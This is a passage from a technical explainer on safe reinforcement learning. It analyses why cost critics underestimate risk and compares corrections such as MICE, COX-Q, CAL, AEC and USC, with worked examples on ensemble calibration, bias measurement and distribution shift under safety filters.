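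These measurements are stronger evidence for the direction of the error than for its cause. Neither CPO nor PID-Lagrangian takes a minimum over actions in the critic's target, so selection would have to act through the policy. Even without selection, a critic would underestimate danger if its estimates started near zero and its training data contained few costs. Researchers could separate the two causes by training a critic for a fixed policy on the same amount of data. Any remaining underestimate could not come from the policy adapting to the critic.

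### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues propose a correction called MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation). The agent stores the unsafe states that its previous policy encountered. When it visits a new state, it finds the ten most similar states in this memory and adds an artificial cost that increases with their similarity to the new state.

For a squared distance l² between two states, the similarity is

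0.001/(l² + 0.001)

The artificial cost is the square root of the ten similarities added together, which the researchers then normalise. Before normalisation, it is about 3.2 if all ten stored states match the new one exactly, 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and 0.10 at a distance of 1. The critic's target becomes

c + β × artificial cost + γ × Q_C(s′,a′)

The weight β rises when the critic's estimate is below the true value and falls when the estimate is above it, so the correction should be largest where the critic underestimates most.

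The researchers tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots must run without exceeding a speed limit. They trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. MICE violated the constraint much less than the comparison methods and earned similar or higher rewards. On the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training, though some unsafe steps may still have occurred. The measured bias also moved close to zero.

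Two more comparisons suggest that the memory itself matters. Using the higher of two critics' estimates, as in the cost version of TD3, reduced the underestimate but did not remove it. Replacing the artificial cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the estimate equally in every state, so it gives the policy little reason to avoid dangerous states.

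MICE also has a convergence theorem, but it covers a finite problem with a lookup table in which the agent visits every entry infinitely often. The rule for β uses the optimal value Q*, which is what the critic is supposed to converge to. In practice, the agent replaces Q* with the cost it observes on trajectories from its current policy. That cost is noisy, and the policy may not be optimal. If the true risk is 0.10 and the critic's estimate is 0.065, nine in ten trajectories contain no failure and make the estimate look too high, so the underestimate is visible only in an average over many trajectories.

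The proof also requires the correction, an artificial cost, to fade away. The rule multiplies β by γ^n at update *n*. For γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.37 at the 100th update and 0.007 at the 500th. The theorem shows that a table eventually reaches the right values once the artificial cost has faded, but not that the estimates are high enough while the agent is still learning.

A separate theorem bounds the expected cost of each new policy by subtracting *I*, the total discounted artificial cost including the weight β, from the CPO bound. With the reported settings, the term for the policy change is again about 1,400 × ε_C. If the normalised artificial cost is at most 1 per step, *I* is at most 100β and shrinks with β. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for MICE than either theorem is.

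### Correcting the critic and limiting exploration

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) combines a more cautious critic with a limit on risky exploration. Its method, COX-Q, has five cost critics, each predicting a range of possible total costs instead of a single average. On the speed-limit tasks, each critic predicts 25 values, and COX-Q discards the lowest five of the combined 125 before averaging the rest. This raises the average by at most about 4% per update, and bootstrapping can compound the increase.

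On the navigation tasks, the researchers trained the policy against a pessimistic estimate based on the higher predicted costs. They kept all the values because costs are sparse in these tasks, and discarding values can hinder learning.

To explore, COX-Q shifts the agent's actions towards higher estimated reward. If the estimated cost is above the limit, it searches for a direction that improves both reward and cost. If the estimate is below the limit, it shortens the shift so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. Bias in the critic's estimate therefore affects how large a shift the second rule permits. With a limit of 0.10, a true cost of 0.10 and an estimate of 0.065, the rule permits a shift that adds another 0.035. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that COX-Q does not effectively control exploration costs while the critic is inaccurate, especially early in training.

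COX-Q was tested on four speed-limit tasks, five navigation tasks and three simulated driving scenarios, with ten random seeds on the first two benchmarks. On the speed-limit tasks, test costs quickly fell almost to zero, and training costs stayed near or below the limit. On the navigation tasks, COX-Q matched or exceeded the rewards of the other off-policy methods, and its bias converged to zero.

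Early in navigation training, however, the critic underestimated costs, and the policy violated its limit in both training and testing. Changing the exploration rule made little difference. The researchers conclude that when costs are sparse, the main bottleneck is underestimation rather than exploration. This matters for safety critics because most learn from a binary signal that is almost always zero.

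In the driving scenarios, the researchers trained each method once and then ran 2,000 test episodes. The table compares COX-Q with Wu and colleagues' method, CAL, and with ORAC, which also explores optimistically but doesn't limit the safety cost of that exploration. This version of ORAC uses the same type of critic as COX-Q. Unsafe events in tests include collisions, leaving the road and serious rule violations, while the training figures cover only the first two.

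| Scenario | Unsafe events | COX-Q | CAL | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Tests | 103 | 193 | 100 |
| | Training | 1,665 | 1,544 | 3,215 |
| Intersection | Tests | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| | Training | 1,123 | 739 | 3,589 |
| T-junction | Tests | 21 | 36 | 33 |
| | Training | 1,794 | 1,675 | 3,837 |

COX-Q had about half as many unsafe events as CAL in testing, but slightly to considerably more in training. Its clearest advantage over ORAC was in training. Each method was trained only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

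None of the methods met the cost limit, which the researchers deliberately set close to zero. Each unsafe event has a cost of 10 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, which allows one event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had 7 unsafe events per 1,000 episodes at the intersection and about 50 per 1,000 when overtaking.

### How much pessimism is enough

A pessimistic correction makes an estimate too high only if it is larger than the error it offsets. In the example with five actions, the lowest estimate is too low by 0.035 on average.

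| Estimate used for each action | Average for the chosen action | Chance of passing a threshold of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.065 | 77% |
| One critic plus 0.02 | 0.085 | 38% |
| Higher of two independent critics | 0.089 | 28% |
| One critic plus 0.06 | 0.125 | 2% |

The true risk is still 0.10, so only the last correction turns the average underestimate into an overestimate. Taking the higher of two critics' estimates still underestimates the risk by about 0.011 on average, even though the example assumes independent errors. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this correction and describes it as a heuristic that makes the filter more conservative where critics disagree.

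Wu and colleagues also base the correction on disagreement between critics. Their method, CAL, trains several critics that differ only in their starting weights, and adds *k* standard deviations to their average estimate. If *k* = 2 and the standard deviation is 0.03, the correction is 0.06, which is enough to offset an underestimate of 0.035. In a state where the standard deviation is only 0.01, the correction is 0.02, and the same underestimate is only partly corrected.

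Early in training on PointButton2, a task in which a robot must press the right button while avoiding obstacles, even the pessimistic estimate did not exceed the true cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sparse costs, which make the values harder to learn.

### What too much pessimism costs

The last correction in the table blocks dangerous actions, but it also blocks many safe ones. With a margin of 0.06 and a threshold of 0.08, an action typically passes only if its true risk is below 0.02. An agent that must take an action with a risk of 0.03 to reach its goal will usually fail. The agent also collects no data on actions it never takes, so an overestimate can persist much longer than an underestimate.

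In Wu and colleagues' tests, a larger *k* generally reduced costs, but too large a value limited the reward. With *k* = 0, violations increased significantly, and on two tasks the policy never settled within its limit. CAL therefore also changes the penalty so that the policy stays close to a good solution once it finds one. The agent then collects more data around that solution, the critics' estimates differ less, and the margin shrinks. This let the researchers use *k* = 0.5 on two example tasks, where the overestimate gradually approached zero.

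*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error on the same benchmarks. A Lagrangian method with a single cost critic exceeded the cost limit on three of the four speed-limit tasks. CAL and another method with pessimistic critics stayed within the limit but learned more slowly. On the navigation tasks, where the limit was 10, those two methods ended with costs close to zero and earned much less reward than COP-Q.

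COP-Q addresses this by accounting for how errors in the reward and safety estimates vary together. It stays pessimistic about safety but reduces unnecessary pessimism about reward. In tests where an episode ends when the robot falls, a two-legged walker fell 13 times on average over 1,000 episodes with COP-Q and 88 times with a method that took the more pessimistic estimate for each objective. More pessimism can lead to more failures, probably because the robot takes longer to learn to walk.

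The safety signal in those results combined staying upright with moving forward. With only a binary signal for staying upright, COP-Q lost its safety advantage, and its training became unstable on two of the robots. The binary signal, which is the kind a typical safety critic uses, made the critics' estimates too similar for the method to work reliably.

### How to measure a critic's bias

To measure the bias, engineers compare the critic's predictions with what happens when the agent acts. In a simulator, they can do this as follows:

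1. Stop training, and fix both the critic and the policy whose risk it is supposed to predict. If that policy includes a filter, keep the filter on.
2. Select state-action pairs from new episodes and group them by predicted risk. Include plenty of pairs just below the threshold, since the filter allows these.
3. Start the simulator from each state, take the chosen action, and follow the policy to the end of the episode. Repeat this many times with different random events.
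4. Average the observed costs, using the same discount factor as the critic, and subtract the result from the prediction. A negative difference is an underestimate.

The average in the last step is a Monte Carlo estimate. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) checks reward critics in the same way, by running several independent continuations from one fixed state. A single continuation is too noisy to judge one prediction, because with a binary cost and no discounting its result is always 0 or 1. For a true risk of 0.10, the standard error is 0.03 after 100 continuations and about 0.0095 after 1,000, so detecting a bias of 0.035 in one state takes closer to 1,000. One continuation from each of 1,000 states gives a similarly precise average for the group but doesn't show which states are responsible for any bias.

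The grouping matters because an overall average can hide the errors that affect a filter. Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions are too high by 0.01, and the other 100, all just below the threshold, are too low by 0.09. The average bias is zero, but the filter lets through actions that are far more dangerous than predicted. Wu et al. and Gao et al. plot the bias over training but don't separate states near the limit from the rest.

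The comparison must use observed costs, not the critic's bootstrapped targets. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), which studies reward critics, a critic soon explained almost all the variation in its bootstrapped targets. This did not mean it predicted the observed results accurately, because the targets were biased.

On a physical robot, engineers usually can't return to the same state 1,000 times, and every failure they count happens on real hardware. They can use recorded episodes instead, but these provide only one continuation per state and no outcomes for actions the filter blocked. The measured bias also applies only to the policy they tested. If they raise the critic's estimates by that amount and then keep training the policy against the corrected critic, the policy can move towards actions whose risk the critic still underestimates, so they have to measure the bias again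 after the last policy update.

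## When ensemble disagreement fails to show error

Measuring a critic's bias takes many test runs, and the result applies only to the policy tested. A margin that the agent could compute for any state and action would be more useful. The tabular and linear theorems provide one, a confidence width that comes with a proof. Deep systems usually replace it with an upper estimate from an ensemble, a group of critics like the one in Wu and colleagues' method, CAL:

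mean + k × standard deviation

The standard deviation only measures how far the critics are from each other, so this is not a confidence bound, although it looks like one. The critics can all be close together and still be far from the true risk.

### Five critics that agree

Suppose the true risk of an action is 0.30, but five critics estimate it as 0.035, 0.045, 0.050, 0.055 and 0.065. Their mean is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.01. With k = 2, the upper estimate is the mean plus two standard deviations, or 0.07, so the action passes a filter with a threshold of 0.10.

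Each estimate is the sum of three parts:

true risk + shared error + individual error

The shared error here is −0.25, and the individual errors range from −0.015 to 0.015. The standard deviation depends only on the individual errors. Adding more critics makes those errors cancel in the mean but leaves the shared error unchanged. The filter would block the action only if *k* were above 5, and the upper estimate would reach the true risk only at *k* = 25. The highest of the five estimates is only 0.065, so using it doesn't help either.

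### What k stands for

If the true risk were normally distributed around the ensemble's mean, with the ensemble's standard deviation, each *k* would correspond to a confidence level. The upper estimate would be at or above the true risk 97.7% of the time for *k* = 2 and 69% of the time for *k* = 0.5.

Wu and colleagues describe their upper estimate as an approximate upper bound that holds with high confidence. The graphs they cite to support this use *k* = 2, but the full CAL method uses *k* = 0.5 on every benchmark task except one, where it uses 0.8. Even if the normal assumption were exactly right, the estimate would be too low in about three cases out of ten with *k* = 0.5.

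Other systems use very different values of *k*. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, subtract four or eight standard deviations from estimated rewards. Under a normal distribution, an error of more than four standard deviations in one direction would occur about once in 30,000 cases. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, add the disagreement between five critics to the cost signal that trains the policy. Their default settings work out to a *k* of about 0.002. This range makes sense if designers choose *k* for good performance, but it means *k* can't be read as a confidence level.

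### Why critics make the same mistakes

Critics in an ensemble usually learn from the same data. If an agent has taken an action with a true risk of 0.30 only five times, there is a 17% chance that it has never seen the action fail. All the critics then learn that the action is safe.

Some designers hide part of the data from each critic so that the critics differ more. In BCPPO, each critic ignores a random 20% of the samples at every update. But the ignored samples change each time, so after ten passes through the data, the chance that a critic has never used a particular sample is about one in ten million. Hiding samples also cannot give the critics data on failures that the agent never experienced.

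The critics also tend to share an architecture and therefore its limitations. In the corridor, every straight-line critic trained by bootstrapping on enough of the random agent's episodes converges to a risk estimate of 0.134 at position 1, where the true risk is 0.247. The estimates of 100 such critics would have a standard deviation of zero there.

Similar critics may also extrapolate in the same way outside the data. If straight-line critics learn the exact risks at positions 2 and 3, they all predict 0.106 for position 1, less than half the true value. Neural networks are more flexible, and their random starting weights can make them disagree in unfamiliar states, but there is no guarantee that they will disagree enough to reveal the error.

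Training the policy to lower the critics' upper estimate of risk still favours actions whose risk they underestimate, and it now also favours actions for which their estimates are similar.

### Shared and independent targets

Bootstrapping can remove disagreement between critics. Suppose an action always leads to an unfamiliar state with a true risk of 0.30, and five critics estimate that risk as 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. With γ = 1 and exact fitting, their estimates for the action depend on the training target.

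| Target for each critic | Estimates for the earlier action | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.124 |
| The average of all five | 0.05 for every critic | 0 | 0.05 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.10 blocks the action in the first case, where independent targets give an upper estimate of 0.124, and allows it in the second. Even the estimate of 0.124 is far below the true risk. If imperfect fitting adds a standard deviation of 0.01 in the second case, the upper estimate is 0.07, as in the first example, and the filter still allows the action.

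CAL gives each critic its own target, whereas BCPPO trains all its critics on the same target. A shared target can also include a safety margin. If every critic in the example learned from the upper estimate of 0.124, the filter would block the action even though the critics agreed.

Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this can go wrong. They study rewards, where a pessimistic estimate is low, but the argument also applies to costs with the signs reversed. In a neural network, raising the estimate for one state-action pair can lower it for another. Suppose the margin is 0.01 for pair A and 0.10 for pair B, and that an increase at B lowers the estimate at A by 0.4 times as much. With shared targets, the margin at A becomes

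0.01 − 0.4 × 0.10 = −0.03

If the estimate for A without any margin is 0.12, the supposedly cautious estimate is 0.09, and the filter allows the action. With independent targets, the agent calculates the standard deviation only after each critic's differences have spread through the network. If the two sources of disagreement are independent, the margin at A is

√(0.01² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.041

The result is an upper estimate of about 0.16. A standard deviation can't be negative, so independent targets never make a cautious estimate optimistic in this way, but the margin may still be too small.

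Ghasemipour and colleagues derive the general formulas for infinitely wide neural networks. To show that the problem also occurs outside that theory, they ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics and random data, and discarded those in which training could diverge. In 221 of the remaining simulations, the shared targets made an estimate that was meant to be pessimistic too optimistic for at least one state-action pair.

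The choice also mattered in their tests with neural networks and fixed datasets. On maze tasks for a four-legged robot, methods with shared pessimistic targets failed completely with both four and 64 critics. The version with independent targets, whose code differed by only two lines, did better than the previous best method. On simpler movement tasks, four critics that shared the lowest estimate as their target did as well as four independent ones, but with 64 critics, performance fell on seven of 12 datasets.

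These scores do not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) attributes the failures of shared targets in the mazes to too much pessimism, which stops the agent from trying new actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues warn of the opposite error. Either error could explain the poor performance, so only comparing the estimates with the true values could show which one occurred.

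### Adjusting the ensemble to observed costs

*Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes such a comparison during training. Its method, AEC, has 10 to 20 cost critics with a shared target. To calculate this target, AEC drops the |K| lowest estimates if K is positive, or the |K| highest if K is negative, and averages the rest. With ten critics and K = 3, for example, it averages the seven highest estimates.

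The agent regularly runs a test episode, compares the critics' estimates with the discounted costs that follow, and adjusts *K* to reduce the average difference. Zhang, Lin and colleagues do this because, in their tests with a simulated one-legged robot, the critics overestimated or underestimated costs depending on how strongly the training penalised cost. No fixed rule for combining two critics worked throughout.

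According to a supporting theorem, the expected bias rises with *K*, so the agent can move from underestimates to overestimates by raising *K*. But the theorem assumes each critic's error is random and centred on zero. In the example with five critics, even the most pessimistic setting, which uses only the highest estimate, would give 0.065 for a true risk of 0.30.

The practical results are good. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested two versions on nine robot tasks with five random seeds. The first had an average cost below the limit on all nine tasks. The second exceeded the limit on four, by less than 0.2% on three and by about 12% on PointGoal1. When they kept the same number of critics but always averaged all of them, performance fluctuated more, so the adjustment to observed costs seems to matter more than having many critics. However, the adjustment corrects an average over an episode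 and doesn't provide a confidence bound for any particular action.

### An uncertainty score from a single critic

Uncertainty can also come from a single critic. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, introduce the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which calculates an uncertainty score for each state-action pair:

gᵀ (G + δI)⁻¹ g

Here *g* is the gradient of the critic's output with respect to its weights, *G* is the sum of *gg*ᵀ over a batch of recorded samples, and δI is a small stabilising term. The score has the same form as the expression under the square root in the linear confidence width, with *g* in place of the fixed features. But *g* changes as the network learns, so the proof for the linear case doesn't apply.

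USC uses the score to weight a conservative penalty during training. The weight increases with the logarithm of the score and doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. Bethell and colleagues argue that uniform pessimism inflates or flattens the critic's output, which leaves the policy with a weak training signal.

Adding the same amount to every risk estimate preserves the differences between them unless some estimates reach a cap on the critic's output. Suppose the cap is 1 and two actions have estimated risks of 0.2 and 0.6. Adding 0.3 to both leaves the difference at 0.4, but adding 0.8 gives both an estimate of 1, and the policy can no longer learn from the critic which action is safer.

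Bethell and colleagues tested their claim on one navigation task by comparing each critic's map of predicted costs with the true one. The error in the map's slopes was 0.58 for a standard safety critic, 1.95 for a conservative one and 0.10 for USC. This supports the claim that the conservative critic gives the policy a poor training signal. But the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, at 0.04 compared with 0.08 for USC. For a filter, that contrast may matter more than the slopes.

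The table shows average costs per episode on all six tasks. The first four involve driving a simulated car, FetchReach uses a robot arm, and HalfCheetah is a running task with a speed limit.

| Task | Limit | No safety critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 9.50 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
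| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 10.30 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 8.19 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

USC had lower costs than the conservative critic on five tasks, though several of the differences are small compared with the variation in results. It exceeded the cost limit on four. The abstract reports about 40% fewer safety violations, which matches USC's reduction on CarButton1 relative to the agent with no safety critic, but the conservative critic had a lower cost than USC on that task.

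USC also revises its most uncertain estimates. It finds similar state-action pairs with less uncertain estimates, interpolates between their values, and trains the critic towards the result. Without this step, average costs were higher on all six tasks. But interpolation adds no new observations. In the corridor, if position 1 were the uncertain one, any average of the risks at positions 2 and 3 would be at most 0.059, while the true risk at position 1 is 0.247. Training towards that average could lower the uncertainty score and still leave the estimate wrong.

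### The case for ensembles

Despite these problems, Wu and colleagues' results give good reasons to use ensembles. Violations increased when they removed CAL's margin. They also report results from an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where a violation meant missing an advertiser's target return. Over four weeks, CAL's violation rate fell from 30.6% to 17.3%, while four other methods started at similar rates and ended between 19.5% and 23.1%.

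The theory also gives a reason to expect more disagreement in unfamiliar states. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' formula for independent targets, the critics disagree because their starting weights are random. Training removes only the differences that the data can resolve. Disagreement should therefore be small for state-action pairs similar to those in the data and can be larger elsewhere.

The recorded rewards do not appear in the same formula, so the disagreement would be the same whether every reward was 0 or every reward was 1. Likewise, the linear confidence width depends on the features the agent has visited and not on the outcomes it observed there. The linear theorems can still guarantee that the width is large enough to cover the error, because they assume that a linear function of the features can represent the true values. An ensemble of ordinary neural networks has no comparable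 guarantee.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that ensembles sometimes needed an extra conservative penalty, especially when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour. They suggest that without examples of poor actions, the critics can't predict the results of such actions accurately. A safety filter can cause this problem by keeping dangerous actions out of the data.

Lower violation rates show that the added pessimism is useful, but not that disagreement adds it where it is needed. Increasing *k* raises the estimates wherever the critics disagree, which could reduce violations even if disagreement were only weakly related to the error. Researchers could test this by replacing the margin with a constant of the same average size. If the ensemble still had fewer violations at the same reward, its disagreement would provide useful information about individual actions.

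Recent designs use disagreement directly in safety decisions. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses it to adjust a safety barrier for autonomous driving. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the standard deviation of a safety critic's prediction can control how strongly a filter intervenes. In these designs, an overconfident critic could weaken the protection just when the agent needs it. Hou and colleagues more cautiously use disagreement only during training, and they warn that agreement between critics does not establish that an action is safe.

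### How often the upper estimate is high enough

An upper bound is calibrated if it is at least as high as the true value as often as it claims to be. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports a related measurement for a filter that uses the highest of four cost estimates. In tasks that differed from the training tasks, the researchers checked whether

estimate now ≥ observed cost + discounted estimate at the next state

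The critic passed this check on between 70.5% and 89.9% of steps, depending on the environment. Using the highest estimate instead of the average raised the share from 78.6% to 89.8% in one navigation task, but lowered it slightly in two of the five environments. The share can fall because this rule raises the estimates on both sides of the inequality.

Passing the check shows only that the critic is consistent with itself, as does a low training loss. For example, a critic that always predicts zero passes on every step where no cost occurs.

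The simulated continuations used to test for bias can also test calibration directly. Engineers first fix *k* and state the coverage they expect, such as 97.7% for *k* = 2. They then measure the actual coverage, which is the share of state-action pairs whose upper estimate is at least as high as the Monte Carlo average for that pair.

The engineers should also report coverage near the filter's threshold separately. With a threshold of 0.10, a test of 1,000 pairs might give these results.

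| Upper estimate | Pairs | Estimate high enough | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| 0.08 to 0.10 | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Above 0.10 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 976 | 97.6% |

Overall coverage is almost exactly as expected, but 30% of the actions that only just pass the filter have a true risk above their upper estimate. The size of each miss also matters, since an upper estimate of 0.09 is nearly harmless if the true risk is 0.091 but not if it is 0.30.

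To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 97.7% in the group near the threshold, the engineers would need to test about 130 independently chosen pairs from that group and find no misses. At 1,000 continuations per pair, that is 130,000 simulated runs.

Even then, the result is an average over the state-action pairs tested. Suppose 95% of those pairs are familiar, with 100% coverage, and 5% are unusual, with 50% coverage. Overall coverage is 97.5%. If the policy changes and half of the pairs it visits are unusual, coverage falls to 75%, even though the critics haven't changed. The test doesn't measure coverage for kinds of states it didn't include.

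Hou and colleagues describe an experiment that creates unfamiliar states by removing a region from the training data, then retrains the critics and checks whether they disagree more there. The experiment also accounts for the smaller amount of data and for noise in the training targets, to isolate the effect of the missing region. In a simulator, engineers could also measure the coverage of the upper estimates inside the removed region. Good coverage there would be evidence that the ensemble can detect that kind of gap in its data, but the agent may later meet a different kind.

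## States the policy has not visited

A working safety filter keeps dangerous actions out of its critic's training data. Training also changes the policy, which may then propose actions in states that the older data hardly cover. This is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and later use.

### How a filter removes its own evidence

In the corridor, a filter with a threshold of 0.1 blocks the step from position 2 to position 1, so an agent that starts at position 2 never gets near the cliff. Every outcome in these episodes is safe, so a straight-line critic trained only on them settles at 0 for positions 2 and 3, which makes it 0 everywhere, including at the cliff. The filter then allows every step, and the agent starts to fall again. A table would keep its old entries for the steps the agent no longer takes.

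A filter can also corrupt the data if the designer records the wrong action. Suppose the agent at position 1 proposes a step towards the cliff, and the filter replaces it with a step towards the exit, which takes the agent to position 2. If the designer records position 2 as the result of the proposed action, the critic learns that stepping towards the cliff is safe. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains its critic on the executed action. Thananjeyan and colleagues do the same for their safety critic, but they train the task policy on the proposed action so that it can learn the results of its own proposals. When they trained the task policy on the executed action instead, their agent rarely completed its task.

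The mismatch also arises when a separate safety policy collects the data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that must lift a bag without spilling its contents. The safety policy may never grasp the bag, yet the critic has to evaluate the task policy's attempts to lift it. The researchers mix data from both policies and smooth the failure signal. On a real arm, their filter achieved an 80% rate of safe task completion, compared with 38% for a filter that switches abruptly between the policies. The mixed data may account for only part of this gain, because the filters differ in several ways.

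Unvisited states are not a problem for a filter that is correct from the start. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that an agent trained behind a filter that guarantees safety loses no performance in the long run. A learned critic, however, needs data to judge what is safe.

### From average error to coverage

A critic can have a low average error and still be useless to a new policy. Suppose the average error on the training data is 0.01, and all of it lies in a region that makes up 1% of the data. The average error inside that region is 0.01/0.01 = 1, the largest possible error for a probability. A policy that spends half its time there meets an average error of

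0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Theorems describe this risk with a coverage coefficient, also called a concentrability coefficient. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it for a policy π as the smallest number C for which

d(s,a)/μ(s,a) ≤ C

for every state and action. Here d is the share of time that π spends on the pair, and μ is the pair's share of the data. If the policy visits the pairs within the region in the same proportions as the data, C is 0.5/0.01 = 50. The average error under the new policy is at most C times the average error on the data, which again gives 0.5. For a root mean square error, the factor is √50, or about 7.

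Some theorems need a limit on C for only one policy, usually the best one. Others need a limit for every possible policy, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a demand for highly exploratory data. An agent that learns from fixed data needs at least the weaker condition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to C, and that if C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) points out that bootstrapping adds to the difficulty because it can amplify errors as they pass backwards.

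A safety filter makes the coefficient C infinite by design, because the critic has to evaluate every action the policy proposes, including those the filter keeps out of the data. If the corridor agent proposes the step to the cliff on 20% of its visits to position 1 and the filter always blocks it, the filtered data contain no example of that step. The ratio is then 0.2 times position 1's share of visits, divided by zero. Older, unfiltered data can make C finite. If 5% of the training data come from the same agent without the filter, C for that agent's unfiltered behaviour is at most 1/0.05 = 20.

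### Small steps and large shifts

Some methods limit how much each update can change the policy, as in the bound for conservative safety critics, but these changes can add up over many updates. With a KL limit of 0.01 per update, a policy can raise the probability of an action from 1% to 50% in about ten updates. If that action leads into the poorly covered region, C rises from 1 to 50 relative to the original data, even though every update stays within the limit.

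The critic can adapt to a gradual shift if the agent enters the region and the critic trains on fresh data from it. A filter that blocks the region prevents this, as does ending the critic's training after an initial phase.

### The safety paradox

*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loss of evidence is a basic obstacle to eliminating violations. As a policy becomes safer, its data contain fewer violations, the critic's estimates get worse, and the policy then becomes less safe. The paper calls this the safety paradox. Rare rewards don't cause the same problem, because an agent that gets better at earning them also collects more examples of them.

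The critic predicts γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, as in Yang and colleagues' feasible policy iteration. A distance D, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, measures how far a state is from a violation. One policy is *safer* than another in a given state if its next step is no more likely to reduce D. This definition depends only on the direction of the next step, not on its size or the overall probability of failure.

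Theorem 1 considers an estimate that averages γ^N over K independent trajectories from the same state. If N has mean m and variance σ², then

expected relative error ≤ |ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^m

The theorem assumes that m and σ² are finite for every state from which the policy can violate the constraint. This is true only if a violation is certain to happen eventually from each of those states. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because the agent may reach the exit and never fall.

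Theorem 2 states that a safer policy has a variance at least as large, under these conditions:

- D is continuous and changes by at most a fixed amount per step.
- The states are far enough from a violation, and the time the agent takes to cover the first stretch towards it is only weakly correlated with the time it takes for the rest.
- Both policies can violate the constraint from these states, and each moves closer to a violation with a probability of at least 0.5 at every step.
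- One policy is safer than the other in all of these states.

Together, the theorems show that the error bound grows as the policy becomes safer. But both policies in the comparison still lead to a violation, so it doesn't apply to a robot that has learned to keep its distance from obstacles.

### A growing bound and the actual error

The paper illustrates its argument with an agent that moves along a line, one step at a time, and is more likely to move towards the violation than away from it. This case is simple enough to compare the bound with the exact error. The table uses a start ten steps from the violation, 100 trajectories and γ = 0.97, the discount factor for costs in the paper's experiments. (The paper's variance formula contains the square of the starting distance. For independent stages it should contain the distance itself, and the table uses the corrected version.)

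| | 90% of steps towards the violation | 60% of steps towards the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to the violation | 12.5 | 50 |
| Variance | 7 | 1,200 |
| Actual relative error (root mean square) | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| Bound from Theorem 1 | 1.8% | 521% |

The safer policy's error is eight times as large here, but its bound is almost 300 times as large. The true value for the safer policy is about 0.30, so an estimate between 0 and 1 can be wrong by at most about 230%, which makes a bound of 521% vacuous.

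More data would not tighten the bound much, because its second term does not contain K. With a million trajectories, the actual error for the safer policy falls to about 0.06%, while the bound is still 511%. Theorem 1 gives only an upper bound on the error, so an increase in the bound does not by itself prove that the error increases.

The theorem also concerns relative error, but a filter compares the estimate itself with a threshold. If the agent moves towards the violation only 51% of the time, the relative error rises to about 16% while the absolute error falls from 0.019 to 0.016.

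A safer policy visits dangerous states less often and so leaves fewer trajectories from them, which is a more direct reason to expect worse estimates. The paper's analysis does not capture this decline in trajectories because it treats K as constant throughout training.

### A second policy that looks for violations

Yang, Teh and colleagues train a dual policy to violate the constraint while staying fairly close to the main policy. When the critic rates more than 95% of recent state-action pairs as safe, the dual policy starts collecting half of the samples, and the total number of samples stays the same.

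The dual policy's data over-represent its own choices, so the researchers weight each sample by the main policy's probability of the action taken divided by the dual policy's probability, multiplied over all steps so far. This product can shrink to almost nothing, so they limit the KL divergence between the policies to 5. That loose limit still allows a typical factor of about 0.007 per step, so violations late in an episode could have hardly any influence on training.

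The researchers tested the method, SAC-FDPI, in 14 simulated Safety-Gymnasium environments with five random seeds each. Eight are navigation tasks with a point robot or a car, and six give robots a speed limit. The most informative comparison is with SAC-FPI, the same algorithm without the dual policy.

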